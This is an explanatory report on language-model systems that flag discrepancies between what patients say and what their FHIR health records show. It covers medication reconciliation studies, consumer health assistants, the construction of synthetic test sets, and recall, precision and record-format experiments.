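# Detecting discrepancies between what patients say and what their health records show with language models, and the risk of missed flags

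## Why patients' accounts and health records disagree

Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now talk with patients about symptoms and drugs while having access to their health records. Some of these systems coach people with long-term conditions, and others do triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. Both use what the patient says and what clinics and hospitals have entered in the record. A clinically relevant difference between the two is called a discrepancy. It may be a contradiction, where the patient's statement conflicts directly with an entry in the record, or an information gap, where the patient mentions something a clinician could act on that is missing from the record.

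A man might tell a coaching app that he stopped his amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, three weeks ago because it made his ankles swell. His record lists amlodipine as active, and his home readings have gone up. If the app relies on the record, the drug seems to have stopped working, and the obvious suggestion is to ask the doctor about a higher dose. If it relies on what he said, he is untreated and his doctor may not know. He may also have the name wrong, since he takes three tablets every morning and the one he dropped could be his diuretic. Neither account alone is enough to show what happened, but the app can still detect the conflict and raise it with him or a clinician.

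### Errors on both sides

Patients forget details about their medications. Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, tested MedTrue, an application that showed patients their drug list before a visit and let them correct it. One of the 14 patients they interviewed had stopped taking two steroids, prednisone and clobetasol, and would not have thought to mention it without seeing the list. Another said that people think of "my blood pressure med" and don't recognize the name hydrochlorothiazide. Patients also simplify what they report. A nurse in the same study described a patient who reported taking Lasix, a diuretic, and whom she had asked why the pharmacy had filled the prescription only about 60% of the time.

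Medication records also become outdated or incomplete. A prescription can stay open until somebody closes it, and nothing happens at the clinic when a patient stops taking a drug at home. Even telling the clinic may not help. One patient had repeatedly asked for a drug to be removed from the list, but it stayed there until MedTrue allowed the patient to delete it. There is often no prescription on record for over-the-counter drugs, herbal remedies, supplements or tablets borrowed from a relative. The problem is worse when a patient has several prescribers. Patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, get their prescriptions from seven different physicians on average, according to research that Gionfriddo and colleagues cite.

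### Medication reconciliation

Clinicians have long used a procedure called medication reconciliation to address this problem. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) divides it into creating a best possible medication history, identifying discrepancies between lists, and resolving them. Hospitals typically reconcile medications when they admit or discharge a patient, and primary care clinics do it too.

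The best possible medication history is the fullest account a pharmacist or other trained clinician can put together of what a patient actually takes. The clinician normally interviews the patient and checks the answers against other sources, such as medicine bottles, pharmacy dispensing data and other providers' records. In the MedTrue trial, pharmacists interviewed patients for up to an hour in a private room after their visit, using a guide with prompts. They then compared the answers with the active drug list in the record and noted every difference.

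That history is the closest to a true list, and researchers judge other lists against it. It still depends a good deal on the patient's memory. The pharmacists said they were confident in 200 of their 224 histories (89%). Taking the history is also slow. *An end-to-end hybrid algorithm for automated medication discrepancy detection* (Li, Spooner and colleagues, 2015) gives two main reasons why clinicians do reconciliation inadequately, which are that it is complex and that they lack time in a busy clinic.

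### How common discrepancies are, and how harmful

Gionfriddo and colleagues randomised six primary care clinics in one US health system, three to the MedTrue application and three to usual care. Pharmacists who did not know which clinics had the application checked patients' medication lists as they stood just after a visit, when staff were supposed to have reviewed them already. They found no discrepancies in 8 of 106 patients (7.5%) in the MedTrue clinics and 9 of 118 (7.6%) in the others. Patients had an average of between four and five discrepancies, and about 40% of a patient's drugs were discrepant.

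Across both arms, 172 of the 224 patients (77%) had at least one drug on their list that they no longer took. For 127 (57%), a detail such as dose, strength or timing needed changing, and 93 (42%) took something that was not on the list. The man with the amlodipine is therefore typical. Most of the discrepancies the pharmacists found would count as contradictions, and far fewer as information gaps.

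These rates are probably higher than they would be for average clinic patients. The pharmacists recruited a convenience sample, and the people who agreed were older and took 11 or 12 drugs on average, compared with 7 or 8 across the clinics. But a coaching service for chronic illness would attract similar patients. An earlier study in the same health system also found a high rate, with 369 of 414 patients (89%) asking for a change when somebody showed them their list.

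MedTrue showed staff patients' corrections to their medication lists, but the lists were no more accurate after the visit. Patients liked the application, and 55% of those who used it removed at least one drug. Staff rated their willingness to recommend it at an average of 0.28 out of 10, complained of slow loading and extra clicks, and may not have used it consistently. The trial also ended with fewer than its planned 300 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the result suggests that a detector may not improve records just by showing discrepancies to staff.

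Only 8% of MedTrue's users added a missing drug unaided, whereas pharmacists found one missing for 40% of the MedTrue patients they interviewed. The two groups differ in age and number of drugs, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is also consistent with people recognising a wrong entry more easily than they recall an absent one. Patients will probably mention few of their supplements to a model that doesn't ask about them.

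It is much less certain how many discrepancies harm patients. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 30% to 90% of unintentional discrepancies at hospital discharge had the potential for a significant clinical impact. That range is old and very wide, and it describes potential harm rather than actual injuries. Evidence on outcomes does not reduce the uncertainty much. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues describe one review of pharmacist-led reconciliation in hospitals that found fewer readmissions and emergency visits, and a similar review that found no significant reduction in health care use. A third review, from the Cochrane network, rated the certainty of the evidence in favour of reconciliation as very low. The frequency of discrepancies is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and a test that only counts how many a system finds will count trivial ones the same as ones that could put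 a patient in hospital.

### How a structured record stores a drug

A health record contains free text, such as a doctor's notes, and coded entries for drugs, allergies, diagnoses and results. The coded entries make up the structured health record. Health systems exchange them in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards body HL7 publishes. In FHIR, each entry is a resource, such as a MedicationRequest for a prescription or an AllergyIntolerance for an allergy.

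The man's amlodipine might appear as a MedicationRequest with these fields:

- a code from RxNorm, the US catalogue of drug names, which links brand names such as Norvasc to the generic drug
- a status, in his case "active"
- the date on which the doctor wrote the prescription
- a dosage instruction, such as one 5 mg tablet daily

The status "active" on a MedicationRequest is easy to misread. It means only that the order still stands, and the patient may not be taking the drug. The prescription date helps somewhat, since a ten-day course of antibiotics from 2023 is over whatever its status. But for a drug that people take for years, the date is very little help in telling whether the patient still takes it.

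FHIR records what a person actually takes in a different resource, the MedicationStatement. It can hold a report from the patient, a relative or a clinician, with fields for who gave the information and when. In R4, the FHIR release generally used in the United States, its statuses include "stopped" and "not-taken". A complete record of the opening case would hold an active MedicationRequest for amlodipine and a patient-reported MedicationStatement recording that he stopped taking it three weeks ago. Both entries would be correct, and a doctor who saw them together would know what to ask him.

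Often the record contains only a MedicationRequest. US Core, the American guide to implementing FHIR, builds the medication list from MedicationRequests and does not require MedicationStatements. Such a list shows what doctors ordered, so the conversation may be a model's only evidence of what the patient takes.

The difference between what doctors order and what patients take also makes it harder to decide what counts as a discrepancy. Pharmacists in the MedTrue trial found that 46 patients (21%) took a drug differently from how it was prescribed, for instance by missing a weekend dose. Gionfriddo and colleagues left these cases out of their totals because the medication list could still be right. A coach could not leave them out so easily, because a patient who skips a blood thinner every weekend has a problem even if the list is accurate.

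### Assistants that can read the record

By late 2026, several large companies offered US consumers assistants that read their connected health records. OpenAI has the widest reach, with more than 300 million people asking ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since July, users on free and paid plans have been able to connect records from supported hospital systems. Anthropic added a similar link to Claude in January, according to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). It works through HealthEx, a startup that collects a patient's records from different providers. Anthropic announced it as a beta for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, though the company's tutorial, *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude*, mentions only Max.

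Microsoft also relies on HealthEx. Microsoft's Copilot Health is in preview for adult US subscribers to Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, *About Copilot Health*). *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* (Thng, 2026) announced that US preview users could soon link their lab results, medications and visit history to the Fitbit app and its AI coach. Google released the coach to paying subscribers in May and expanded the Fitbit app to take in medical records too (Google, *A new era for your health and wellness*, 2026).

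With the user's consent, Amazon's Health AI can draw on medical history, medications, lab results and clinical notes through a nationwide exchange for patient data. The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reports that the service expanded beyond members of One Medical, Amazon's primary care chain, in March. Amazon itself described a gradual rollout with a waitlist.

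None of these connections guarantees a complete record. HealthEx's network covers more than 50,000 provider organisations, but Microsoft warns that some are missing. If the assistant cannot find a drug that the patient mentions, the record may have a real gap, or the drug may be listed in the files of a clinic that the user never connected. Claude also fetches only the data it needs for each question, as Anthropic explains in its tutorial. The connector's directory page, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, lists separate tools for medications, allergies, conditions and lab results. Fetching less data is good for privacy, but if a patient asks about a rash and wrongly denies any drug allergy in passing, the model can catch the error only if it looks up the allergies.

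OpenAI warns users that a drug may stay on their list after they stop taking it, as in the opening case, and asks them to tell ChatGPT when something changes. If a user writes that they no longer take a drug and asks for an update, ChatGPT will correct the profile it keeps, but it cannot change the provider's record, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The man's doctor would therefore still see amlodipine as active, and the two lists would disagree. This arrangement also works best for people who know that their record is wrong and think to say so. Someone who mentions the stopped drug halfway through a complaint about his ankles isn't asking for an update, so the assistant has to connect the remark to the record unprompted.

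### Earlier systems that compared two accounts

Very little research before mid-2024 used AI to compare patients' accounts with their health records. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues searched five databases in June 2024 for studies that applied AI to any part of medication reconciliation and found 94. All 94 covered building the medication history, nearly always by extracting drug names and doses from clinical notes or by recognising pills in photographs. Only two also covered identifying discrepancies between lists, and none covered resolving them. Two studies used transcripts of conversations between patients and physicians as a data source.

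Only one of the 94 compared the patient's own list with another source. This web application retrieved the drug list from the record, let patients confirm the entries and add missing ones, and flagged the differences. Patients used a form, so the software didn't have to recognise relevant remarks in conversation.

The review's search predates the assistants described above and most of the work on language models that act as health agents. The review also excluded studies of allergies and adherence (whether patients take drugs as prescribed), and tools that ran only on fixed rules. A system that catches a patient denying a documented penicillin allergy would not have qualified. The count of two is therefore a fair picture of AI for drug lists up to 2024, but it covers only part of discrepancy detection in general.

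In the other study, Li and colleagues compared the drugs in doctors' free-text notes with the discharge prescriptions for 271 children with several chronic illnesses at a Cincinnati hospital. They checked only from the notes to the prescriptions. A check in reverse would have produced false alarms, because the discharge list also included drugs from other providers that were not in the notes. The same caution applies to a conversation, because a patient who does not mention a drug has not denied taking it.

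### Flags, missed flags, recall and precision

A flag is a system's report that it has found a discrepancy. A missed flag, or false negative, is a real discrepancy that the system doesn't report. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a system processes 1,000 statements from patients, and 50 of them conflict with the record or add something important to it.

| | Real discrepancy | No discrepancy | Total |
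|---|---|---|---|
| System raises a flag | 40 | 20 (false alarms) | 60 |
| System raises no flag | 10 (missed flags) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, which doctors usually call sensitivity, is the share of real discrepancies that the system flags, here 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real discrepancy, here 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%. When recall is low, patients are left with problems that nobody has noticed. Low precision means more false alarms, which waste reviewers' time and may lead them to stop reading carefully.

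Accuracy is a bad measure here because a system that never raised a flag would classify 950 of 1,000 statements correctly (95%) while missing every discrepancy. The system in the table classifies 970 correctly (97%).

Li and colleagues' program detected discrepant drugs with a recall of 65.2% and a precision of 71.5%, so it missed about a third of the discrepancies, and more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. Recall was 82.5% when they gave the matching step drug entries that annotators had marked by hand, so much of the loss came from the earlier step of reading the notes. Their machine learning methods predate today's language models, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do.

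Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Anyone can measure precision by checking which flags are right, but the ten missed flags in the table leave no output to check, so they have to be identified from another source. For real patients, that source can be a best possible medication history, which takes up to an hour of a pharmacist's time per patient. It takes less work to write discrepancies into test cases deliberately, as researchers at the health technology company Verily did with synthetic records in 2026.

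## Building test cases with known discrepancies

The accuracy of a recall figure depends on the list of real discrepancies used to calculate it. If testers found only five of the ten missed flags in the hypothetical table above, they would calculate recall as 40 / 45, or 89%, instead of 80%. A pharmacist can produce the list by taking a full medication history, clinicians can do so by comparing conversations with the records, or researchers can plant the discrepancies themselves.

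### Where the known answers come from

A pharmacist can take a medication history fairly quickly. In *A multicentre, double-blind, randomised, controlled, parallel-group study*, a 2013 trial in emergency departments, pharmacists needed a median of 29.5 minutes per patient, although one history took 135 minutes. Telephone interviews took 15.7 minutes on average in *Evaluating the quality, feasibility and patient satisfaction of medication history taking*, a 2025 pilot study. MedTrue patients had between four and five discrepancies each. At half an hour per patient, a pharmacist could therefore collect about 240 discrepancies in under 30 hours. However, many of those would probably be minor, and a medication history does not cover unrecorded symptoms or diagnoses.

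The method also misses some people and some drugs. The emergency pharmacists often could not inspect the medicines and had to rely on written lists or a call to the patient's home. A Danish study, *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department*, left out patients with no active prescription on file, which would exclude anyone who takes only herbal remedies. A Dutch study, *Differences in medication reconciliation interventions between six hospitals*, excluded patients who could not be interviewed, for instance because of a language barrier.

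A pharmacist's medication history doesn't quite fit a coaching app, because the pharmacist asks about every drug and the app has only what the patient happens to mention. If a patient takes St John's wort and never brings it up, the history will show a discrepancy with the health record that no system could have found in the conversation. A fair test would have to separate the drugs the patient mentioned from the rest, so researchers would need both the conversation and the history from the same few days.

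Clinicians who read the conversation beside the record avoid this problem, and they can find conflicts about allergies and symptoms as well as drugs. The main drawback is the time this takes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* that annotators needed about 12 hours per note for a similar task, comparing hospital notes with database tables. Where conflicts are rare, clinicians find none in most of what they read, and even careful readers miss some.

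Researchers who plant discrepancies don't have to search for real ones. They choose a record, decide what the patient will say that conflicts with it, and know the right answer before the system runs. They can write as many dangerous cases as they like and rerun them on every new model. But the test then contains only discrepancies the researchers thought of, in words they imagined a patient would use. They also choose the mix of cases, so the results can't show how many discrepancies a system would miss among a thousand real patients. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Verily, used planted discrepancies. It is the fullest published test of a system that looks for discrepancies in conversation.

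### Four classes and two further labels

The Verily detector turns a conversation into short stored statements about the patient, called memories, and compares each one with the record. It puts every memory into one of four classes, which include the two kinds of discrepancy, contradictions and information gaps:

- Agreement: the statement fits the record. A patient says she takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, every morning, and the record lists it as active.
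- Contradiction: a patient thinking of buying a peanut butter bar says he has no major allergies, but the record lists a peanut allergy.
- Information gap: a patient mentions a supplement that nobody has entered.
- No clinical relevance: routine coaching talk, such as a step goal or a favourite place to walk.

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. Pugh and colleagues' detector prompt treats "too busy to walk today" as irrelevant. But if a work schedule keeps a patient from following the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, that counts as an information gap, since the record may name the diet. A patient saying her anaemia resolved years ago, when the record still lists it as active, also counts as an information gap. That is odd, because a patient saying she has stopped a drug the record lists as active counts as a contradiction, and both statements conflict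 with an active entry. Planning high-intensity training with active heart disease is another information gap, although the danger comes from what the record does contain.

These definitions may partly explain why the detector classed 176 of its 205 detections as information gaps, when most of the discrepancies in the MedTrue trial would count as contradictions. Pugh and colleagues offer another explanation, that undocumented information comes up in coaching conversations more often than direct conflicts do. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the reference labels they describe have no field for the class. It can check whether the detector found a discrepancy, but not whether it assigned the right class.

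Each discrepancy also has a severity grade of low, medium or high, according to how much harm it might cause. A condition that the patient reports as resolved would typically be low, and stopping a prescribed drug without medical advice would be high. A separate yes-or-no label, "safety-critical", marks a discrepancy that could lead to acute harm if nobody acts on it. Taking half the prescribed dose may be graded only medium and still be safety-critical.

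The test set has 83 safety-critical scenarios but only 53 high-severity ones, so at least 30 of the safety-critical scenarios are low or medium severity. A service that alerted clinicians only to high-severity discrepancies would miss all of these, even if it detected and graded every discrepancy correctly.

### How Pugh and colleagues built the test set

The test cases started from real text messages between patients and health coaches. For *Human-Human Health Coaching via Text Messages* (2020), Gupta, Di Eugenio and colleagues recruited patients at a university clinic in Chicago who wanted to be more active, gave them Fitbit trackers, and had trained coaches text with them about weekly walking goals. One group did this for four weeks and another, two years later, for eight. Only the later group had consented to sharing their messages, so the Verily data presumably come from that group.

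Pugh and colleagues divided 3,665 turns of dialogue from 26 patients into 432 sessions, with an average of 8.5 turns each. They put messages within a four-hour window into the same session and limited each session to 48 hours. Patients and coaches talked mostly about steps, habits and motivation, and clinical contradictions rarely came up. The team also did not have the patients' own health records.

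Pugh and colleagues replaced the missing records with simulated ones from Synthea, open-source software that generates patients' medical histories in FHIR format. According to *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a study of how models read medication records, Synthea draws on clinical guidelines, public health statistics and US census data. Pugh and colleagues inferred each patient's age, gender and likely conditions from the messages and generated 50 to 100 candidate records per patient. They scored the candidates mainly on how well the conditions and drugs matched, and kept one for each patient. The chosen records contain an average of 26 conditions, 7 drugs and 47 procedures.

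Synthea makes it easy to know the right answer. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* took each patient's true medication list from the MedicationRequests with the status "active". That would be a mistake with a real patient, as the amlodipine case showed, but a simulated patient exists only in the record, so the record can't be wrong about her. To create a discrepancy, someone has to invent facts about the patient that the record missed.

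Pugh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 243 test scenarios from each patient's simulated record and real coaching messages, about nine per patient. Of these, 119 were low severity, 71 medium and 53 high. Diagnoses feature in 121 scenarios and prescriptions in 92, but allergies in only six, so missing one allergy lowers the detection rate for that category by 17 percentage points.

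Gemini then turned each scenario into a conversation and an answer key, in two separate steps. In the first, it received the full record and wrote a text exchange in the style of the real ones. The clinical detail had to come up naturally, for instance while the patient explained what was keeping them from meeting a walking goal. In the second step, it received only the finished conversation and listed the memories that a system should extract from it.

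Withholding the record in the second step keeps the answer key fair. If a patient mentions "that blood pressure pill" and the record lists lisinopril, a model that can see the record might write "stopped lisinopril" in the key. A system would then lose marks for leaving out a name the patient never gave.

Finally, the team inserted the 243 synthetic sessions among the 432 real ones in date order. This produced 26 long transcripts with 675 sessions and 951 expected memories, 429 of them from synthetic sessions. In the main test, the detector ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a different model from the one that wrote the scenarios.

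### What the labels leave uncertain

Gemini, not a clinician, labeled scenarios as severe or safety-critical while generating them. Pugh and colleagues warn that this weakens their results on severity and safety. Safety recall is based on the 83 cases Gemini labeled safety-critical, so if some labels are wrong, it may include harmless cases or leave out dangerous ones.

Pugh and colleagues consider plain detection robust to label quality. That is mostly fair, because a detector can flag a stopped drug whatever severity grade it was given. But the claim assumes that all 243 scenarios contain a real discrepancy that a careful reader would find in the dialogue, and they report no clinical check of this. All four work for Verily and designed both the detector and its test, so an outside check would be useful.

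Two digital health practitioners with clinical backgrounds rated 104 of the expected memories, from 4 of the 26 patients. They judged whether each memory reflected what the patient had said and whether a coach would benefit from remembering it, and they rated none as inaccurate. Their instructions covered only the transcripts and the memories, not the health records. Their ratings therefore support the answer key for extraction, but they are not evidence that a statement conflicts with the record or that the conflict is dangerous. That would require clinical adjudication, in which clinicians decide case by case whether there is a discrepancy and how serious it is, and nobody did this for the Verily test set.

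Because the real sessions were paired with simulated records, a drug that one of the 26 patients actually took would appear in her record only by chance. If it was missing, a flag would be correct under the rules of the test, even if her doctor had prescribed the drug and recorded it properly. The real sessions can therefore show whether the detector mistakes small talk for a conflict, but not how often it would raise needless flags against patients' own records.

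### Changing the record and keeping the question

Researchers can avoid labels made by a language model if they change the record in controlled ways and let a program work out the answer. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, did this at Oracle Health AI with 225 Synthea patients and produced 18,000 tasks. One type of task is to check whether a patient received a particular vaccine at a particular visit. The researchers prepared four versions of the record:

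| Immunization entries in the record | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| One with the status "completed" | Supported |
| One with the status "not-done" | Refuted |
| None | Insufficient evidence |
| One of each | Conflicting evidence |

They ran the program again on every version to confirm the answer and compared the versions with one another. When they deliberately introduced faults, such as a change in the wording of the question, the program still accepted every version, but comparing the versions exposed all 192 faulty sets. Two clinical reviewers independently labelled 24 cases and agreed on 22.

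In one experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a hint about how FHIR marks a completed visit. The share of tasks it got entirely right rose from 40.7% to 51.3%, but where the correct answer was insufficient evidence, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Judging by the logs, it seems that without the hint the model often failed to find the visit, and so gave the right answer without having seen the relevant entries.

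A discrepancy detector could do well on information gaps without ever reading the medication list. Every drug a patient mentioned would seem to be missing from the record, so the detector would pass every test case with an unlisted drug. Testers can catch this by pairing each such case with another in which the patient says the same thing and the record lists the drug.

*PatientFlowSynth* can't replace a test based on conversation. Its questions have fixed wording, and they cover diagnoses, immunisations and test results but not drugs or allergies. It also doesn't include patients who forget things or get a name wrong.

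### Checking clinical notes against tables

Kwon and colleagues had people find discrepancies in real records. Their benchmark, EHR-ReasonCon, compares doctors' and nurses' free-text notes with structured tables from the same hospital stay. It uses 105 notes from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of intensive-care patients.

Eight trained annotators marked 8,042 items, such as drugs, symptoms and test results, in the notes and labelled each one consistent or inconsistent with the tables. Two annotators worked on each note independently and then resolved their disagreements, consulting medical professionals on complex cases. Another reviewer then reviewed all 105 notes. Where both annotators had marked an item, they gave it the same label 88.8% of the time. At 12 hours per note, the work comes to about 1,260 hours, or double that if the 12 hours is per annotator.

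The annotators labelled 2,195 items (27%) inconsistent. In a further analysis, Kwon and colleagues found that 51.3% of the discrepancies conflicted with a table entry and 48.7% had no supporting entry, which correspond roughly to contradictions and information gaps. The share with no supporting entry was higher in nurses' notes (57.5%), probably because much of what nurses observe at the bedside is never entered in the tables. The most common conflicts were over timing. A similar conflict with a patient's account would be if she said she stopped a drug in March but the record showed May.

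Kwon and colleagues also built a detector, EHR-Inspector, and tested it with four language models. It did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reaching a recall of 65% to 73% under strict grading, depending on the type of note, and a precision of 63% to 66%. An earlier method using the same model had a recall of 26% to 45%. With the weakest model, GPT-OSS 20B, EHR-Inspector's recall was 22% to 27%. With every model, EHR-Inspector most often failed because it stopped searching before it had enough evidence. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

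In these recall figures, Kwon and colleagues count every item that the system found and labelled correctly, including the consistent ones. The figures show that the task is difficult, but not what share of discrepancies the models detected. As with accuracy, a program that never reported a discrepancy could score well. About 84% of items in physicians' notes are consistent, so finding every item and calling it consistent would earn about 84% there, more than the 73% that EHR-Inspector achieved.

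The benchmark also leaves out past history and future plans, because the tables cover only the current hospital stay. It would probably exclude a note that a patient had stopped taking amlodipine before admission, although a coaching app would need to check that kind of statement.

### One test case in full

One published example from the Verily test resembles the amlodipine case. The specification below combines that example with entries from a sample record published by Pugh and colleagues, which lists the same drug. The specification also adds a control. SNOMED CT is a catalogue of codes for diagnoses and other clinical terms.

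| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Record entry | MedicationRequest: lisinopril 10 mg oral tablet, RxNorm code 314076, status "active", written 2 July 2019 |
| Related entry | Condition: essential hypertension, SNOMED CT code 59621000, active |
| Patient's statement, 21 August 2019 | She stopped lisinopril a few days ago because she thinks it was making her dizzy |
| Expected memory | The patient has stopped lisinopril because she believes it caused dizziness |
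| Expected flag | Contradiction, citing the lisinopril entry by its code |
| Severity | High |
| Safety-critical | Yes, until a clinician has reviewed it |
| Control | Same statement, but the record shows lisinopril as stopped: agreement, no flag |

The expected memory follows the published one, which doesn't say when she stopped taking the drug. A stricter test would require this detail, because a clinician would want to know it. Pugh and colleagues do not print a safety label for this example, and the "yes" in the table is provisional. The sample record also lists ischaemic heart disease and a latest blood pressure of 107/73. A clinician could reasonably label the case either way, because they might worry about a heart patient going without the drug, or suspect that the dose was too high and had caused the dizziness.

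## Preparing the health record for the model

The lisinopril entry in the test case above is short because Pugh and colleagues had already condensed the record. Health systems send much longer entries. FHIR data usually comes as JSON, a text format that labels every value and nests some values inside others. In JSON, the same prescription looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
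  "status": "active",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [{
      "system": "RxNorm",
      "code": "314076",
      "display": "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet"
    }],
    "text": "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet"
  },
  "authoredOn": "2019-07-02"
}
```

A full entry also points to the patient, the visit and the prescriber, and it identifies RxNorm by a web address instead of its name. The Verily detector received this line instead:

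```
[MedicationRequest] lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (active) [authored: 2019-07-02] [RxNorm:314076]
```

The one-line version of a prescription keeps the drug, strength, status, date and code. A current model could read either this or the full version of a single prescription, but a record may hold thousands of entries, so the shorter version helps.

### Length, refills and old entries

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the records of real hospital patients, which averaged about 9,000 resources each. Written out as JSON, a record came to about 3 million tokens, and giving a model the whole record consistently failed.

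Most people who use a coaching app probably have shorter records, but even a modest record can exceed a model's input limit. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the longest record was under 27,000 tokens. Llama-Poro-2-70B answered 92.6% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records but only 6.2% on the longest quarter, which exceeded its limit. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 92.6%, and part of that drop may reflect harder questions.

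Much of the record's length is repetition. Synthea, the software that generated the Verily records, creates a new MedicationRequest for every refill. After 25 years of chronic illness, a patient can have hundreds of entries for a handful of drugs, according to *Serialisation Strategy Matters*. Old prescriptions also appear beside current ones in the same format. The sample record that contains the lisinopril also lists an amoxicillin capsule from 2010, and only the status and date show that the course is over.

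Merging refills into one line per drug removes most of the repetition. RxNorm makes this fairly safe because each strength of a tablet has its own code, so a change from 5 mg to 10 mg would still show. The developer must then decide which other entries to include, how to format them, and how to show their age and status.

### An experiment with four formats

Sanjoy Pator, an independent researcher, tested the effect of format in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*. He generated 200 synthetic patients aged 40 to 75, each with at least ten years of prescriptions and between 1 and 16 active drugs (the median was 5). He wrote out each patient's prescriptions in four ways:

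- raw JSON, much like the example above
- a table with columns for drug, code, status, date, dose and frequency, oldest entries first
- a clinical narrative, with one sentence per entry and the active drugs first, under their own heading
- a timeline, with one line per entry in date order and the status written on each line

Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received every patient's list in every format, for a total of 4,000 runs. The models had to list the names of the active drugs exactly as they appeared, and the prompt defined active drugs as those with the status "active". This task is much easier than finding a discrepancy, but a model that can't list a patient's current drugs will have trouble detecting that the patient has stopped one.

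Recall in this experiment is the share of a patient's active drugs that the model listed, and precision is the share of the names it listed that were correct. Pator combined them into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A system with 67% precision and 80% recall, like the hypothetical detector in the first section, has an F1 of 0.73. Pator calculated F1 for each patient and then took the average:

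| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

The fifth model, BioMistral-7B, had further training on medical papers. It scored zero in every format and mostly produced garbled text or repeated the prompt.

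Switching from raw JSON to the narrative raised Mistral-7B's F1 by 19 points. The narrative also sorted the drugs under headings, so a model could copy the names under the first one. Pator didn't test JSON sorted under similar headings, so the gain may come from the sorting rather than from small models reading prose better than code.

The JSON was also not quite raw, because some patients' full lists were too long for the smaller models. Pator limited it to 100 entries, keeping every active drug and filling the remaining places with the most recent history. The prompts for 13 patients still exceeded the length Mistral-7B was built for. Even if the model had failed on all 13 for that reason, those failures would account for at most 6.5 of the 19 points.

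Pator recommends raw JSON for models as large as Llama-3.3-70B, but the evidence for that is weak. He tested only one model of that size, and the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. With the record written as a narrative, the model listed the drugs perfectly for 197 of 200 patients and gave unreadable output for the other three. With JSON, it listed them perfectly for 196 and was slightly wrong for four.

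### How the scoring affects the results

Pator scored the answers by exact string matching. If the record had "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet" and the model wrote "metformin 500mg", he counted both a missed drug and a wrong one. Correct answers in slightly different wording therefore lowered both recall and precision.

Llama-3.3-70B did poorly on the timeline, scoring zero for 25 patients. Pator suggests that the model had trouble reasoning about dates, but he also found that most of its wrong names were real active drugs with the RxNorm code added at the end, as in the timeline itself. The added codes probably explain much of the poor result, since a pharmacist would have accepted those answers.

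Exact matching makes the scores too low, while the clean synthetic records probably make them too high, because real records have missing fields and inconsistent names. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing formats than for predicting how well a model would perform in a clinic.

The models left out active drugs more often than they added wrong ones. Mean precision was at least as high as mean recall in all 20 combinations of model and format, and higher in 15. Mistral-7B, given raw JSON, missed hydrochlorothiazide in 34 of the 53 patients who had an active prescription for it. In the MedTrue trial, one patient did not recognise the name of this drug.

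Recall also fell as the number of active drugs rose. Mistral-7B found 96% of active drugs in patients who took one and 24% in patients who took 11, although presumably few patients took that many. Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 80% at ten or more drugs, but Llama-3.3-70B stayed near perfect up to 16. The length of the history made no difference. Patients in the MedTrue trial took 11 or 12 drugs on average, so a small model would do worst with the patients who most need a check.

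All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Current leading models would probably list active drugs almost perfectly in any sensible format. *EHRStruct* (2025) tested four formats on stronger models, including several in the Gemini and GPT series. Plain-language descriptions helped with some reasoning tasks, but no format helped consistently on tasks that needed clinical knowledge. Comparing a patient's remark with a record needs that knowledge, so changing the format may do little for a strong model.

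### When a search misses an entry

A developer can let the model search the record instead of preparing a summary in advance. Frew, Bheda and Tripp (*FHIRPath-QA*, 2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write a short query for each question instead of reading the retrieved entries, which cut the average number of tokens from 629,829 to 1,609. But none of the models they tested answered more than 42% of questions correctly without extra training.

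Searching also helps only if the model does it, and it may not when a patient denies an allergy in passing, as in the earlier case. Retrieving everything to be safe can make answers less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that, even when the model had retrieved every entry it needed, it answered more questions correctly if it had retrieved fewer irrelevant ones. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reported that, on most datasets, models also did better with only the related clinical notes than with all of them.

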